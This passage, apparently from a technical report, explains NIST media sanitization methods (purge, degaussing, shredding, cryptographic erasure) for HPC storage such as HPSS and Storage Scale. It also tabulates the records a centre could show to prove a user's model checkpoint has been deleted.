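| Destroy | Recovery with the best laboratory techniques | No | Melting or incinerating the drive or tape |

A NIST purge is different from a scratch purge, which only unlinks files and doesn't meet even NIST's lower standard, "clear". It also differs from a purge in the HPSS Collaboration's *HPSS for IBM Storage Scale*, which frees disk space but keeps the file. A centre that tells a user it has purged a checkpoint should say which kind of purge it means.

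Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that overwriting a flash drive may miss its spare areas. In their example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical capacity, but the user can reach only 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold most of the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. A sanitize command can cover the whole drive, but the centre has to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly.

Magnetic media, including tape, can also be degaussed, or erased with a strong magnetic field. The field has to suit the medium, and existing equipment may be too weak for newer types. Degaussing doesn't work on flash. In HPSS, neither repacking nor reclaiming a tape would fall into any of the three categories, because both leave the old data in place.

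Chandramouli and Hibbard also advise against shredding media unless they held only the least sensitive data, because data is now stored so densely that small pieces may hold a useful amount. Oak Ridge shredded Summit's drives, which was probably enough for open research data, but under the draft's advice shredding would be a poor choice for unpublished model weights.

Cryptographic erasure counts as a NIST purge only if all the data was encrypted before it reached the medium and the centre erases every copy of the key, including those in backups. Destroying the key isn't enough if a team saved a checkpoint before turning on encryption. For software encryption, the draft recommends adding another method unless the centre is confident that it has protected the keys and destroyed all copies.

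The final version covers cryptographic erasure in more detail and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable, according to NIST (2025). This matters for Storage Scale, whose master keys are on a separate server. The final version refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or a standard the organization has approved for details of other techniques.

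NIST's methods mostly apply to whole devices, but a centre usually wants to remove one team's checkpoint from drives that also hold other people's work. Chandramouli and Hibbard prefer erasing the whole device, because it is hard to be sure that partial erasure has reached everything. They accept partial erasure when the alternative is no erasure at all, and note that separate encryption keys can make partial erasure possible. For storage rented in the cloud, such as HPSS's secondary copies at Amazon, destroying the key may be the only option, because the customer can't reach the drives.

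### What a centre could show as evidence

A user who asks for proof that a checkpoint is gone could reasonably expect different records for each method:

| Method | Records the centre could show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Unlinking or a scratch purge | A list of deleted files with dates, like NERSC's | Snapshots, tape copies and freed blocks |
| Deleting snapshots | The creation dates of all remaining snapshots | Freed blocks and copies elsewhere |
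| Destroying the key | Logs of the rewrapping, the key's removal and the memory purge on each node; expiry dates of key backups | Unencrypted copies and unrecorded copies of the key |
| Overwriting or sanitizing a drive | The tool's completion status and any errors | Areas the tool couldn't reach, and drives replaced earlier |
| Destroying the medium | A certificate with serial numbers, method, date and signature | Any drive or tape missing from the list |

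Cryptographic erasure is hard to check by inspection because the encrypted data is still there. If an administrator tries to open an old copy and fails, this proves only that the node can't get the key at that moment. The logs are stronger evidence if different people run the key server and the storage. Gerrard and colleagues recommend this separation so that even someone with full control of the cluster can't change the keys.

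A destruction certificate identifies a drive but not the files that were on it. Once a checkpoint's layout is gone, the centre might have to account for every drive in the file system, including those it replaced after faults. For tape, an old backup of the HPSS catalogue could show which cartridges held the checkpoint.

Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organization already knows where its sensitive data is, and warn that otherwise it will probably lose control of some media. They recommend tracking each device from its arrival, because a record made at the end shows only that the centre erased that device. Transfer logs and searches for files of the right size can reveal some forgotten copies, though a renamed or bundled checkpoint is easy to miss. If a team member copied the weights to another university two years ago and nobody wrote it down, that copy would still work even if every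 record in the table were accurate.
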